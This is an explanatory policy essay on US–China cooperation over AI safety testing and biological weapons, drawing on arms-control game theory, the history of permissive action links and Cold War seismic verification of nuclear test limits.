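# Can rival states cooperate on AI safety testing and on preventing biological weapons?

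## What would be agreed, and when rivals keep agreements

Biological weapons use living organisms or their toxins to spread disease. A 1972 treaty forbids states to make them, but the Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, secretly violated it for years. Frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at any given time, may help people design pathogens or break into computer networks, and their operators may lose control of them. Developers and governments therefore run safety tests to measure whether a model can do dangerous things, whether it tends to do them, and whether a user can get it to do them despite its safeguards.

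*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) notes that the two countries build the most advanced AI systems and that each sees AI as critical to its contest with the other. An epidemic or a runaway AI program that started in one country could reach the other, so each has some stake in how careful its rival is. Whether a democracy and an authoritarian rival can make and keep agreements about such dangers is an old question. The United States and the Soviet Union faced it for four decades over nuclear and biological arms. Such agreements are less common than the fame of the Cold War treaties suggests. *Enemies in Agreement*, by the political scientist Jane Vaynman (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

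In an authoritarian state, voters cannot remove the rulers, and the press, the courts and the scientific institutes answer to those rulers. A rival is a state that another state competes with for power and might one day fight. A state can be one without the other, and democracies have had both authoritarian friends and democratic rivals. The hard case is a state that is both closed and hostile, as the Soviet Union was and as many in Washington now consider China to be.

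"Cooperation" also covers very different undertakings. The two governments could do any of these things:

- share test methods, such as a way to find out whether a model can help someone to create a new pathogen
- warn each other of a serious AI accident or attack through an agreed line, an incident channel
- test their own models to a common standard, so that a result from Shanghai means the same as one from San Francisco
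- accept limits on the models that they build or release
- bar their own armed forces from making biological weapons, as the 1972 treaty does
- deny biological weapons to terrorists, for example by controlling who can buy the materials.

A government gains more from secretly building a forbidden weapon, which may win it a war, than from hiding an accident from its rival, which saves it some embarrassment. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics comes from having different items on this list in mind. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Erica Lonergan treats the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure, because it restrains nobody's AI and has no enforcement behind it. Such a measure is a voluntary step that makes a state's conduct easier to see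 without proving that it complies with anything. The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 was another. These steps require much less of states than limits and bans do, and they are easy to take and easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sending other European states the data on its armed forces that it had promised them.

### The temptation to cheat

Suppose two states consider a deal under which each gives up a weapon or a dangerous line of AI research. If both keep to it, each gets 3, in some unit that combines safety and money saved. A state that cheats without the other noticing gets 5, because it alone has the banned weapon or research. If the other side notices, the deal collapses and the cheating state gets 1, which is also what each state gets if they never sign.

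Let p be the probability that the other side detects cheating. On average, cheating then pays

5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p.

Keeping the deal is worth 3 to a state, which is more than the 5 − 4p it can expect from cheating only when p, the chance of detection, is above 0.5. If both states know that detection is that likely, each can distrust the other and still expect it to comply. This is why so much of arms control depends on verification, the process of checking whether another party is keeping an agreement.

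The more a state could gain by cheating undetected, the better verification has to be. If undetected cheating were worth 9, the average value of cheating would be 9 − 8p, and p, the chance of detection, would have to exceed 0.75 to deter it.

The example also assumes that detected violations are punished. Sceptics have reason to doubt this, and better satellites would not fix the problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, contends that the US government is typically reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because officials want to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps honouring agreements long after the other side has stopped. If a government acts on only half of the violations it detects, the cheat's chance of being punished falls to p/2, and cheating yields 5 − 2p on average. Even with perfect detection, that is 3, the same as honesty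 yields.

### What checking gives away

Closer checking can help a deal hold by making cheating easier to detect, but it also exposes more secrets. The most reliable method is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility to check what goes on there, and they see more than they came to check. Suppose each side loses k times p from exposed secrets, whether or not it cheats. A deal is then worth 3 − kp to a state that keeps it. At p = 0.5, the minimum for restraint, that is 3 − 0.5k, which beats the 1 from no deal only if k is below 4. If k is 2, the deal is worth 2 and both should sign. If k is 6, the deal is worth nothing, and both keep arming even though they would prefer mutual restraint and neither intends to cheat.

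*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that any workable deal has to meet two requirements. Inspections must be likely enough to reveal cheating (the transparency requirement), and they must not give the inspecting side too great a military advantage (the security requirement). No deal is possible when inspections thorough enough to meet the first requirement would violate the second. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully account for the rarity of arms control, because a state can always prove its innocence by letting the other side look.

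The toy version treats the harm from lost secrets as fixed. In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, the harm comes from what the inspecting state does next. Once it has learned where its rival is weak, it may do better by attacking or arming than by honouring the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses inspection, because the inspector cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem a deal is always available, however tempting the prize for cheating. The same is true in the toy version. If k is zero, the two sides can push p up towards 1, and the value of cheating falls to 1 whether the undetected prize is 5 or 500.

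States can avoid the problem when they can monitor each other well enough from outside. Coe and Vaynman call an arrangement that relies on spies, satellites and newspapers a closed deal, and one that needs the inspected state's help an open deal. If each side's own intelligence already gives a detection probability of 0.4, inspectors need to add only 0.1 to reach the threshold of 0.5, and the cost at that threshold falls from 0.5k to 0.1k.

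Between the world wars, the major naval powers agreed to limit their fleets in the Washington and London treaties. A battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch, and the British Admiralty thought it unnecessary to inspect ship numbers. The same powers never managed to limit aircraft or armies. Those limits would have needed inspectors, because aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production and conscription could fill an army quickly. Britain refused inspection because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would find out and stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

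The same problem had its most destructive effects in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein's life, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. By inspecting either, the United States would have learned how to reach him at a time when it was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That is true only if Washington wanted Iraq disarmed more than it wanted Saddam gone, and its covert campaign against him gives some reason to doubt that. Even if they are wrong about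 the war, the case still supports their narrower finding that an innocent state may have good reasons to refuse inspection.

The arms races in the cases studied make up almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. For the early Cold War, the account of the Soviet side relies on occasional public statements.

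The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Nearly everything of military interest is dual-use, meaning usable for both peaceful and military or harmful ends, so the label alone explains little. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace it with two measures: how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. In the example, a technology whose military and civilian uses look alike needs a higher p, and one in wide use has a higher k, because an inspector who comes to check one thing also sees many others.

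It is hard to tell whether nuclear material is for civilian or military use, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, and inspectors who visit one learn little about a country's other weapons, so states have accepted intrusive inspections. Warships are widespread but easy to tell from civilian ships. Agreement is least likely for technologies that are both widespread and hard to distinguish by use. Vaynman and Volpe put five of the 24 arms technologies they examined in this "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement they found covering any of the five is the ban on biological weapons, which has major verification problems.

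They expect attempts to control military AI to fail for the same reasons. To tell a military system from a civilian one, an inspector might need access to its inner workings, which could expose much else. They advise making rules about behaviour, whose effects others can see, instead of possession, although states could then respond only after the damage was done. This is a serious argument against a treaty limiting military AI, but a much weaker one against an incident channel or an exchange of test methods, where nobody has to prove that something is absent.

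### Precautions that pay for themselves

If a precaution instead has a burden of 1 and a benefit of 2 for the state that takes it, the state comes out 1 ahead whatever its rival does. A government that "cheats" by skipping the precaution hurts only itself. No inspection is needed, so k can be as high as one likes.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls these two situations contingent cooperation and demonstrated cooperation. Contingent cooperation is restraint that benefits a state only if the other side also shows restraint, as in the arms deal above. Demonstrated cooperation is a step that each state takes for its own benefit and lets the other see. The newsletter's example is synthesis screening, in which companies that make custom DNA or RNA check each order and customer before shipping. Neither government wants an epidemic to start in its own country, so each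 has reason to require screening at home and show the other that it has done so.

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks from its own systems because its own security requires it, and talks between them help both do it better. He would reject a deal in which Beijing offered safety measures in exchange for looser American controls on chip exports, since a government that tests its models only as a concession will test them badly.

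The weakness of this idea is that some precautions are not worth adopting alone. Suppose a precaution burdens the state that adopts it by 3 units and benefits each state by 2. If both states adopt it, each ends up 1 ahead. A state that adopts it alone loses 1, while its rival gains 2. This precaution is contingent, so the problem of cheating returns. A few weeks of testing before a model's release may well be worthwhile for a state acting alone, but a year's delay while a rival catches up probably is not, at least in the eyes of a government that believes it is in a race. Screening has a similar limit. As ChinaTalk concedes, a buyer can split a dangerous order among companies in several countries, and catching that may eventually require governments to share information they would rather keep. Sheehan accepts that the parallel approach might prove insufficient.

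Sharing test methods also risks capability spillover, in which a rival becomes more powerful by learning how to make or test a technology safely. This concern is central to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which examines how to do so "without diffusing technology". A test for whether a model can design a pathogen may contain hints on how to build a model that can. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Those percentages are illustrative, and nobody has a method for measuring either effect in advance. Officials who think the race is close will argue over even a small gain in capability.

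He also hopes that talks will build confidence even where the two sides don't trust each other. American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese assurance, but in a long technical conversation they can tell whether the other side has thought hard about a danger. This is useful, though less for preventing weapons than for preventing accidents, because a state can understand a danger and still build the weapon, as the Soviet officials who ran a secret biological weapons programme did.

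### When rivals have reached agreement

The payoffs so far were fixed in advance, but in practice governments have to decide how much avoiding a danger matters to them, and they may disagree. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) sets three conditions for an agreement on AI: the parties must perceive the same threat, agree that it needs addressing, and be few in number. Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, thinks current calls for an accord on AI and biological weapons are disconnected from reality.

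The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the model for a shared perception of threat. It frightened leaders who already remembered a world war, and AI has caused no comparable fear. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), Kevin Allison argues that Washington and Beijing define risk differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. Emily Otto replies, in effect, that they have common ground because neither side wants to lose control of its own AI systems. Terrorism could be another shared threat. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urges the two governments to keep AI models from helping "bad actors" acquire biological or chemical weapons, which would not require either government to give up anything it wants for itself.

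The parties also do not need to share a motive. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons to negotiate, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) adds that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Lewis stresses a risk of mixed motives, that China may be tempted to negotiate in order to slow the United States down.

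Allison reads Beijing as believing that it can manage the risks of AI without pausing development. If he is right, Beijing would not agree to limits for now, but it could still agree to warnings or talks. His forecast of "at best, a working group, hotline, or framework" was close to what the two presidents announced days later.

The demand for few participants is the most contestable of the three. Lewis would keep the subject away from the United Nations because every additional party makes agreement harder. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, wants a UN process, arguing that verification needs access to the places where the risks are and that states seldom obey rules they did not help write. Ryan is responding to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who proposed a coalition of democracies to coordinate regulation and restrict adversaries' access to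 chips. Lewis and Ryan both think that an arrangement without China would achieve little. Beyond that, the right number of participants depends on what is being agreed. Two governments are enough to run an incident channel, but they cannot keep dangerous DNA from terrorists if a company in a third country will sell it.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, gives a different account of when rivals reach agreements in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He argues that rivals limit a strategic technology either when they are evenly matched or when one of them has concluded that it cannot win. The nuclear treaties of 1979, 1991 and 2010 set identical ceilings for two roughly equal arsenals. The missile treaty of 1987 favoured the United States, and Moscow signed because Mikhail Gorbachev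 had decided his country could not afford the race. Neither condition holds for AI, because American companies are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones and China still believes it can overtake them. McGuire concludes that Washington should first convince Beijing that it cannot catch up.

The record fits this fairly well, but least well where it would matter most. McGuire counts the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 as a case of parity because its terms were identical for both sides, but the United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Unequal powers therefore seem able to agree to equal terms when the agreement limits something that does not decide the contest between them.

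### Closed states and changeable democracies

The sceptics' most intuitive argument is that a dictatorship can cheat more easily because nobody inside can expose it. No free press reports on its laboratories, and no law protects a scientist who talks to foreigners. Outsiders learned of most of Iraq's biological weapons programme only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. In a democracy, journalists, legislators and disgruntled employees do much of the verification that would otherwise fall to inspectors.

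Coe and Vaynman explain that this makes a deal harder in two ways, by affecting both p and k. The closed state is hard to observe from outside, so its rival needs inspectors. But it also has more to hide that has nothing to do with the agreement, such as corruption, economic weakness or dissent in the army, so inspectors could do it more harm. During the Cold War, the United States therefore pressed for inspection while the Soviet Union resisted, and each could believe the other was acting in bad faith.

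Democracies also keep secrets, as the British refusals of the 1930s show, and they sometimes leave agreements or never join them. In 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the biological weapons ban, as Ryan recalls. It left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the second Trump administration has rolled back US efforts at AI governance and attacked other countries and organisations that tried to coordinate theirs.

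Secret cheating is more dangerous than open withdrawal because it gives the rival no time to respond, which matters a great deal when the weapon can kill on a large scale. But open withdrawal also does damage. A rival that expects an agreement to last one presidential term will give up little for it and will be slow to dismantle anything it cannot rebuild. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a bureaucratic version of the same problem: senior American officials change every four years, responsibility is scattered among agencies, and there may be nobody to carry out a promise made by two presidents.

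Vaynman argues that this kind of instability can make an agreement possible. A government that is sure its rival will cheat does not negotiate. A change of leader or a political crisis in the rival state makes it less sure, and an agreement with strict monitoring begins to look worth the risk. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican losses in Congress. The following year, Reagan's officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant what they said. Both sides were still unsure of each other when they signed the missile treaty in December 1987.

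## Sharing nuclear safety devices with rivals

A nuclear weapon that goes off by accident, or because an officer acts without orders, is a disaster for its owner too, so a country benefits from locking its own weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. It wanted the Soviet Union to do the same.

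### How the locks work

The locks were originally a response to worries about America's allies. By the early 1960s the United States had nuclear weapons in several European countries. Only the president could lawfully order their use, but *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes doubts in Washington about whether the law would restrain an allied army in a crisis. There were also worries about terrorists and rogue American troops. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (Executive Office of the President, 1962), the file on his order, includes a crash programme by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to fit them to the weapons in Europe.

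The lock's design is still secret. Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has never held a clearance, worked out a probable version from published engineering papers. The lock probably consists of switches on the path that carries the high voltage the detonators need to fire. Every detonation has to use that path, and a tamper-resistant skin stops anyone from wiring around the switches. The lock's security depends on the code, so a thief who takes the lock apart does not learn how to open it. Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and too many wrong guesses disable the weapon permanently. Early locks were much cruder, and an expert could bypass some of them.

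American generals disliked the locks at first because they saw them as a sign of Washington's distrust and because the locks might fail in a war. They changed their minds when they saw that they could place locked weapons close to the front without fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them. So even a pure safety device made the arsenal more usable. A country that has the locks may also fail to use them properly. According to Bellovin, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, and the launch code on American strategic missiles was eight zeros.

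The Kennedy administration was willing to share the idea of the locks with the Soviets. A Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders would have killed Americans, and Washington might have retaliated before learning that Moscow had not ordered the launch. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, spoke publicly about the American precautions at an arms control conference in Michigan. The Soviets did not need a blueprint, because once their engineers knew that a weapon could be locked with a code its crew did not have, they could build their own version.

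### Why the United States helped some rivals and not others

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) why a state with good safety technology shares it with some nuclear rivals but not others, when an accident anywhere threatens everyone. Ding compares four episodes, using archives and interviews with people in senior positions. The United States shared basic safety and security technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, and complex technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007. It withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003.

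The usual explanations for not sharing these devices are that helping a rival is too politically damaging for a government, or that the help may spread the ability to make weapons. Ding argues that these explanations neglect the technology itself. A country can explain a simple device to another in a conversation, because the recipient needs only the principle. A modern lock is embedded deep in a weapon's circuits, and fitting one requires tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Scientists from the two countries have to work side by side for a long time to pass it on. The country sharing its lock may have to reveal how the lock connects to its warhead, and the recipient may have to reveal the inside of its own warhead. Ding claims that they will manage this only if earlier technical cooperation has built enough trust for them to teach the method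 without giving away the design.

The Soviet case fits, but accounts differ on what Moscow did with the idea. Ding writes that the Soviet Union had adopted such locks by the late 1960s. Bellovin reports that the United States offered the technology in 1971 and that the Soviets declined, preferring to have the army, the KGB and a political officer watch one another. Both may be right, since a government with its own locks has little reason to accept an enemy's. But if the Soviets relied mainly on people watching one another, the most famous success of this kind of sharing had less effect than its reputation suggests.

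Russia in the 1990s is the best evidence that close contact makes it possible to share complex safety technology. American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, and such sharing followed. But Russia was then poor, in turmoil and on fairly good terms with Washington, so it was hardly a rival in the sense that China is now. The case therefore cannot show whether trust among scientists would have been enough without the political thaw.

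Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and American officials had reason to fear that extremists might seize one. According to a 2025 RAND commentary, officials objected to sharing locks because Pakistan, once confident of its control, might keep its weapons closer to readiness, which would raise the overall danger. This concern was plausible, because American generals had accepted locks for much the same reason, that better control would allow greater readiness. A recipient also has reason to be suspicious, because a foreign-designed lock could contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

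### China's request

The Chinese case is the hardest test for Ding's argument, because a participant has since published a detailed account of it. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker describes more than four decades of contact between the two countries' nuclear scientists. Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997, so he has a stake in the story.

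In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, and he took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument was also weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance protects against new nuclear powers, and it counts China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, among the existing ones. (Against helping Pakistan the same argument was much stronger.)

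Complexity does not explain this refusal well either. According to Bellovin, half of the American locks were still mechanical combination locks as late as 1981. Washington could have described a simple lock to the Chinese without opening up a warhead, as it had to the Soviets twenty years earlier. Agnew's errand looks like a case of Washington refusing to share a simple technology, which none of the four episodes involves. Ding's Chinese case begins in 1990, by which time the locks were more sophisticated.

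China needed the safety technology. In 1994 Hecker and colleagues told the Department of Energy that China had designed its weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside goes off at a single point by accident. They also lacked the less sensitive explosives that make such an accident unlikely. The Americans suspected that Russia might already have helped China with locks. If so, the American refusal to help had kept nothing from China, and Washington had given up whatever it might have learned by helping.

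By then the two sides had plenty of technical contact. Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978. In 1990 the Chinese showed Lop Nur and other weapons sites to five Americans, although they knew that three of them worked on foreign intelligence. When Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in return, Washington refused. China was the more closed state, but it was more willing to host visitors because it was behind and had more to learn from contact than to lose.

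The best argument for American caution was that help with safety could also improve a rival's weapons laboratory. In October 1994, while Hecker's delegation was spending a week at China's main weapons laboratory discussing science and safety, the laboratory tested a device at Lop Nur. Hecker learned only later that the test had proved the principles of a more advanced generation of warheads. He also thinks the Chinese wanted to learn how Americans ran a weapons laboratory more than they wanted any particular secret. They went on to build a weapons establishment much like the American one. Hecker tells this in defence of the exchanges, since it undercuts the charge that China simply stole its arsenal. But it also points to a cost that Ding's account underplays. The tacit knowledge needed to give useful help with safety is close to the knowledge needed to run a good weapons laboratory, and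 scientists who carefully withhold every blueprint may still pass some of it on.

Sharing has less of a downside when both countries have similar expertise. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Hecker writes that American scientists dealt with the Russians as peers, whereas China "would clearly have more to learn."

The exchanges stopped mostly because of politics. The State Department confined them to guarding nuclear material and preventing proliferation, and officials from six agencies supervised every step. Many in Washington worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained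 secret design information by spying, but judged that it had probably used this to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel advised the government to keep scientific contacts under review rather than end them. Congress ignored this advice, and China broke off contact with the American laboratories.

An attempt to resume cooperation in 2003 failed over the wording of a letter. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted it to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial".

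Ding and Hecker disagree less than this suggests. Complexity helps explain why politics could do so much damage. McNaughton gave his speech in an afternoon, and no later Congress could undo it. Help with a modern lock takes years of joint work, which an election, a spy scandal or an offended general can end. But Ding's account cannot predict when such events will happen, and they decided the outcome in the Chinese case.

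### Locks for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars use nuclear history, notes that Ding's findings bear on proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". The phrase suggests something that stops unauthorized people from using a dangerous system. Bellovin's account of the nuclear lock shows a weakness in the comparison. The lock works because every detonation must use one path, which engineers can block. Nobody has found such a path in an AI model, and someone who holds a copy of a model's trained parameters can usually retrain it to remove its safeguards.

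A deeper difference is that much of what makes an AI model safer also makes it more useful, whereas a better lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND's commentary gives three examples. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This can teach a model the values of the Chinese Communist Party as easily as American ones. The second is interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. It has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. The third is a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

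That test is the clearest case of a safety method that a government cannot share without also sharing capability. It typically consists of practice systems to break into and a program that scores each attempt. A developer who receives the full test can run the same exercises many thousands of times, reward the model whenever it succeeds, and so train it to be a better attacker. The example of human feedback is much less convincing. American companies published the method years before RAND wrote, and Chinese developers already use it, so withholding it now would protect nothing.

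An if-then commitment, by contrast, reveals almost nothing. A developer promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the company will not release it until specified safeguards are in place. That is the whole method, and nobody can build a stronger model from it. Like the lock of 1962, it is an idea that the other side can adopt with its own engineers and for its own reasons. The developer still needs to test whether the model has the ability, but one government can tell another which dangers to test for without sharing the test exercises.

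RAND recommends roughly the same limit, considering it safer to discuss risk-management protocols, the thresholds at which a model should cause alarm, and accident reporting than to share technical methods. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of the Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it and American officials had little experience with it. RAND concedes that even these talks could make China bolder, because Chinese forces might put a somewhat more reliable system to military use before it was reliable enough.

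This is sensible advice for a government that wants to avoid giving anything away, but it limits how much good the talks can do. A reporting rule helps officials learn from an accident but does not make a model less likely to cause one. If the worst danger is that developers cannot control a very capable system, a rival may most need the technical help that RAND would withhold. RAND replies that even a few months' lead could matter if progress becomes much faster. Its case for secrecy is strongest for methods that only the leading laboratories know, and it weakens as Chinese researchers discover them independently, which RAND expects to happen sooner or later.

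RAND also urges the two countries to start expert contacts early, because it concludes from the history of the locks that a lack of earlier engagement impeded help to China. Hecker's account casts doubt on this, since American and Chinese weapons scientists had already known each other for sixteen years by 1994, and that was not enough to secure the help. Contacts lasted in areas less closely tied to weapons. American laboratories helped to secure radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and the two governments later opened a training centre for nuclear security outside the city. Official work on nuclear security has since stopped, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. In July 2026 NTI helped to bring experts from both countries to that centre for a Track II dialogue, in which participants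 do not represent their governments.

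## Measuring nuclear tests and inspecting missiles

When rivals agree to limit weapons, each side wants proof that the other is keeping to the limit, whereas a country can copy a rival's idea for a lock without proving that it has done so. The United States and the Soviet Union developed their most thorough method of proof for a single quantity, the size of an underground nuclear explosion, and it took them sixteen years.

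In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after learning overnight that the secretary of defense insisted on it. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, but 150 kilotons interfered least with American weapons work.

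Cheating on this limit would probably have brought only a modest benefit. The treaty let both sides test above the limit until 1976, and they used the time to test large warheads. The director of Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later told the Senate that these tests had given the United States the data it needed for its next strategic weapons, and that he assumed the Soviets had done the same. President Reagan's Pentagon thought the benefit was larger. It argued that most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, so an illegal test at 300 to 450 kilotons would be useful.

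### The dispute over Soviet yields

An underground explosion shakes the Earth as an earthquake does, and stations thousands of kilometres away record the waves. Seismologists average the recordings into a magnitude, m, on a scale where one extra unit means waves ten times as large. They then work out the yield, Y, in kilotons, from a formula of the form

m = a + b log Y,

where the logarithm is to base 10 and the constants a and b come from past explosions of known size. The constants depend on the rock. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, the rock deep under the Nevada test site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy. Under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, it is cold and solid, so an explosion of the same size produces much larger waves at a distance. Khalturin,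 Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these formulas for the two sites:

- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

If a Soviet test registers magnitude 6.1, the Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, or a yield of about 160 kilotons, which is close to the limit. The Nevada formula gives log Y = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The National Academies quote slightly different constants, which give about 140 and 390 kilotons for the same reading.

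American officials had no Soviet explosions of known yield from which to build a Soviet formula. They used Nevada's instead, and from 1977 they subtracted a correction from the Soviet magnitudes first. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, report that the government chose a correction of 0.2, although two separate seismological methods pointed to about 0.45. For the reading of 6.1, the choice makes this difference:

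| Correction | Corrected magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.10 | about 490 kilotons |
| 0.2, the US government's choice | 5.90 | about 280 kilotons |
| 0.45, the seismological estimate | 5.65 | about 140 kilotons |

The United States had seen this error in one of its own tests. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, where the rock also carries waves well, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons. Yet van der Vink and Paine write that the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre recommended only about half the correction that the data supported, because it wanted to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That was a reasonable way to avoid missing a violation, but a method designed to err towards overestimates cannot serve as evidence that violations have occurred. From 1981 the Reagan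 administration used it as such evidence, repeatedly accusing Moscow of "likely" violations.

Sceptics considered the correction itself a scandal. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* charges that the Carter administration adopted it to avoid confronting Moscow, making tests of about 300 kilotons legal on paper. It also charges that within a year the Soviets were again testing at apparently twice the limit. The magnitudes of Soviet tests did rise in those years. Suspicion is understandable when a government changes how it measures tests after finding violations, but Pentagon researchers had demonstrated the difference between the sites in the early 1970s, before the treaty existed.

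Seismic waves that travel along the Earth's surface provided a check that did not need the disputed correction, because the hot rock deep under Nevada hardly weakens them. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* used them to estimate the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 at close to 150 kilotons each. Evernden and Marsh got somewhat higher figures even with the full correction, putting the five largest at about 175 kilotons on average, within a range of 155 to 195. They could not tell whether those tests had gone slightly over the limit or the correction was still a little too small. The evidence therefore rules out the doubling that Washington alleged, but not a small excess. An understanding attached to the treaty tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

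### Error and deterrence

Every measurement also had a random error, which officials put at a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of the readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 might therefore be 300, and concluded that the Soviets could cheat within that margin. But a country that cheats cannot choose which way the error will fall. A 300-kiloton test has only about 1 chance in 40 of registering as 150 or less, and the same chance of registering as 600 or more. A weapons programme needs many tests, and if the errors are independent, the chance that two such tests both pass as legal is about 1 in 1,600.

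The same random error can make a state that obeys the 150-kiloton limit appear to break it. If a state tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half its tests will measure above 150. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could measure above the limit, depending on the method, and that about as many American tests did under the same method.

False alarms weaken the incentive to comply. In the earlier example, the deal is worth 3 to a state that keeps it, 5 to a state that cheats undetected, and 1 to everyone if it collapses. If p is the chance of detecting a real violation and f is the chance that an honest state is wrongly accused and the deal collapses, complying is worth 3 − 2f on average and cheating is worth 5 − 4p. Complying is therefore the better choice only if p is above 0.5 + 0.5f. With f at 0.2, p has to exceed 0.6. A government that lowers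 its threshold for declaring a violation raises both p and f, and can end up with a weaker deal than before.

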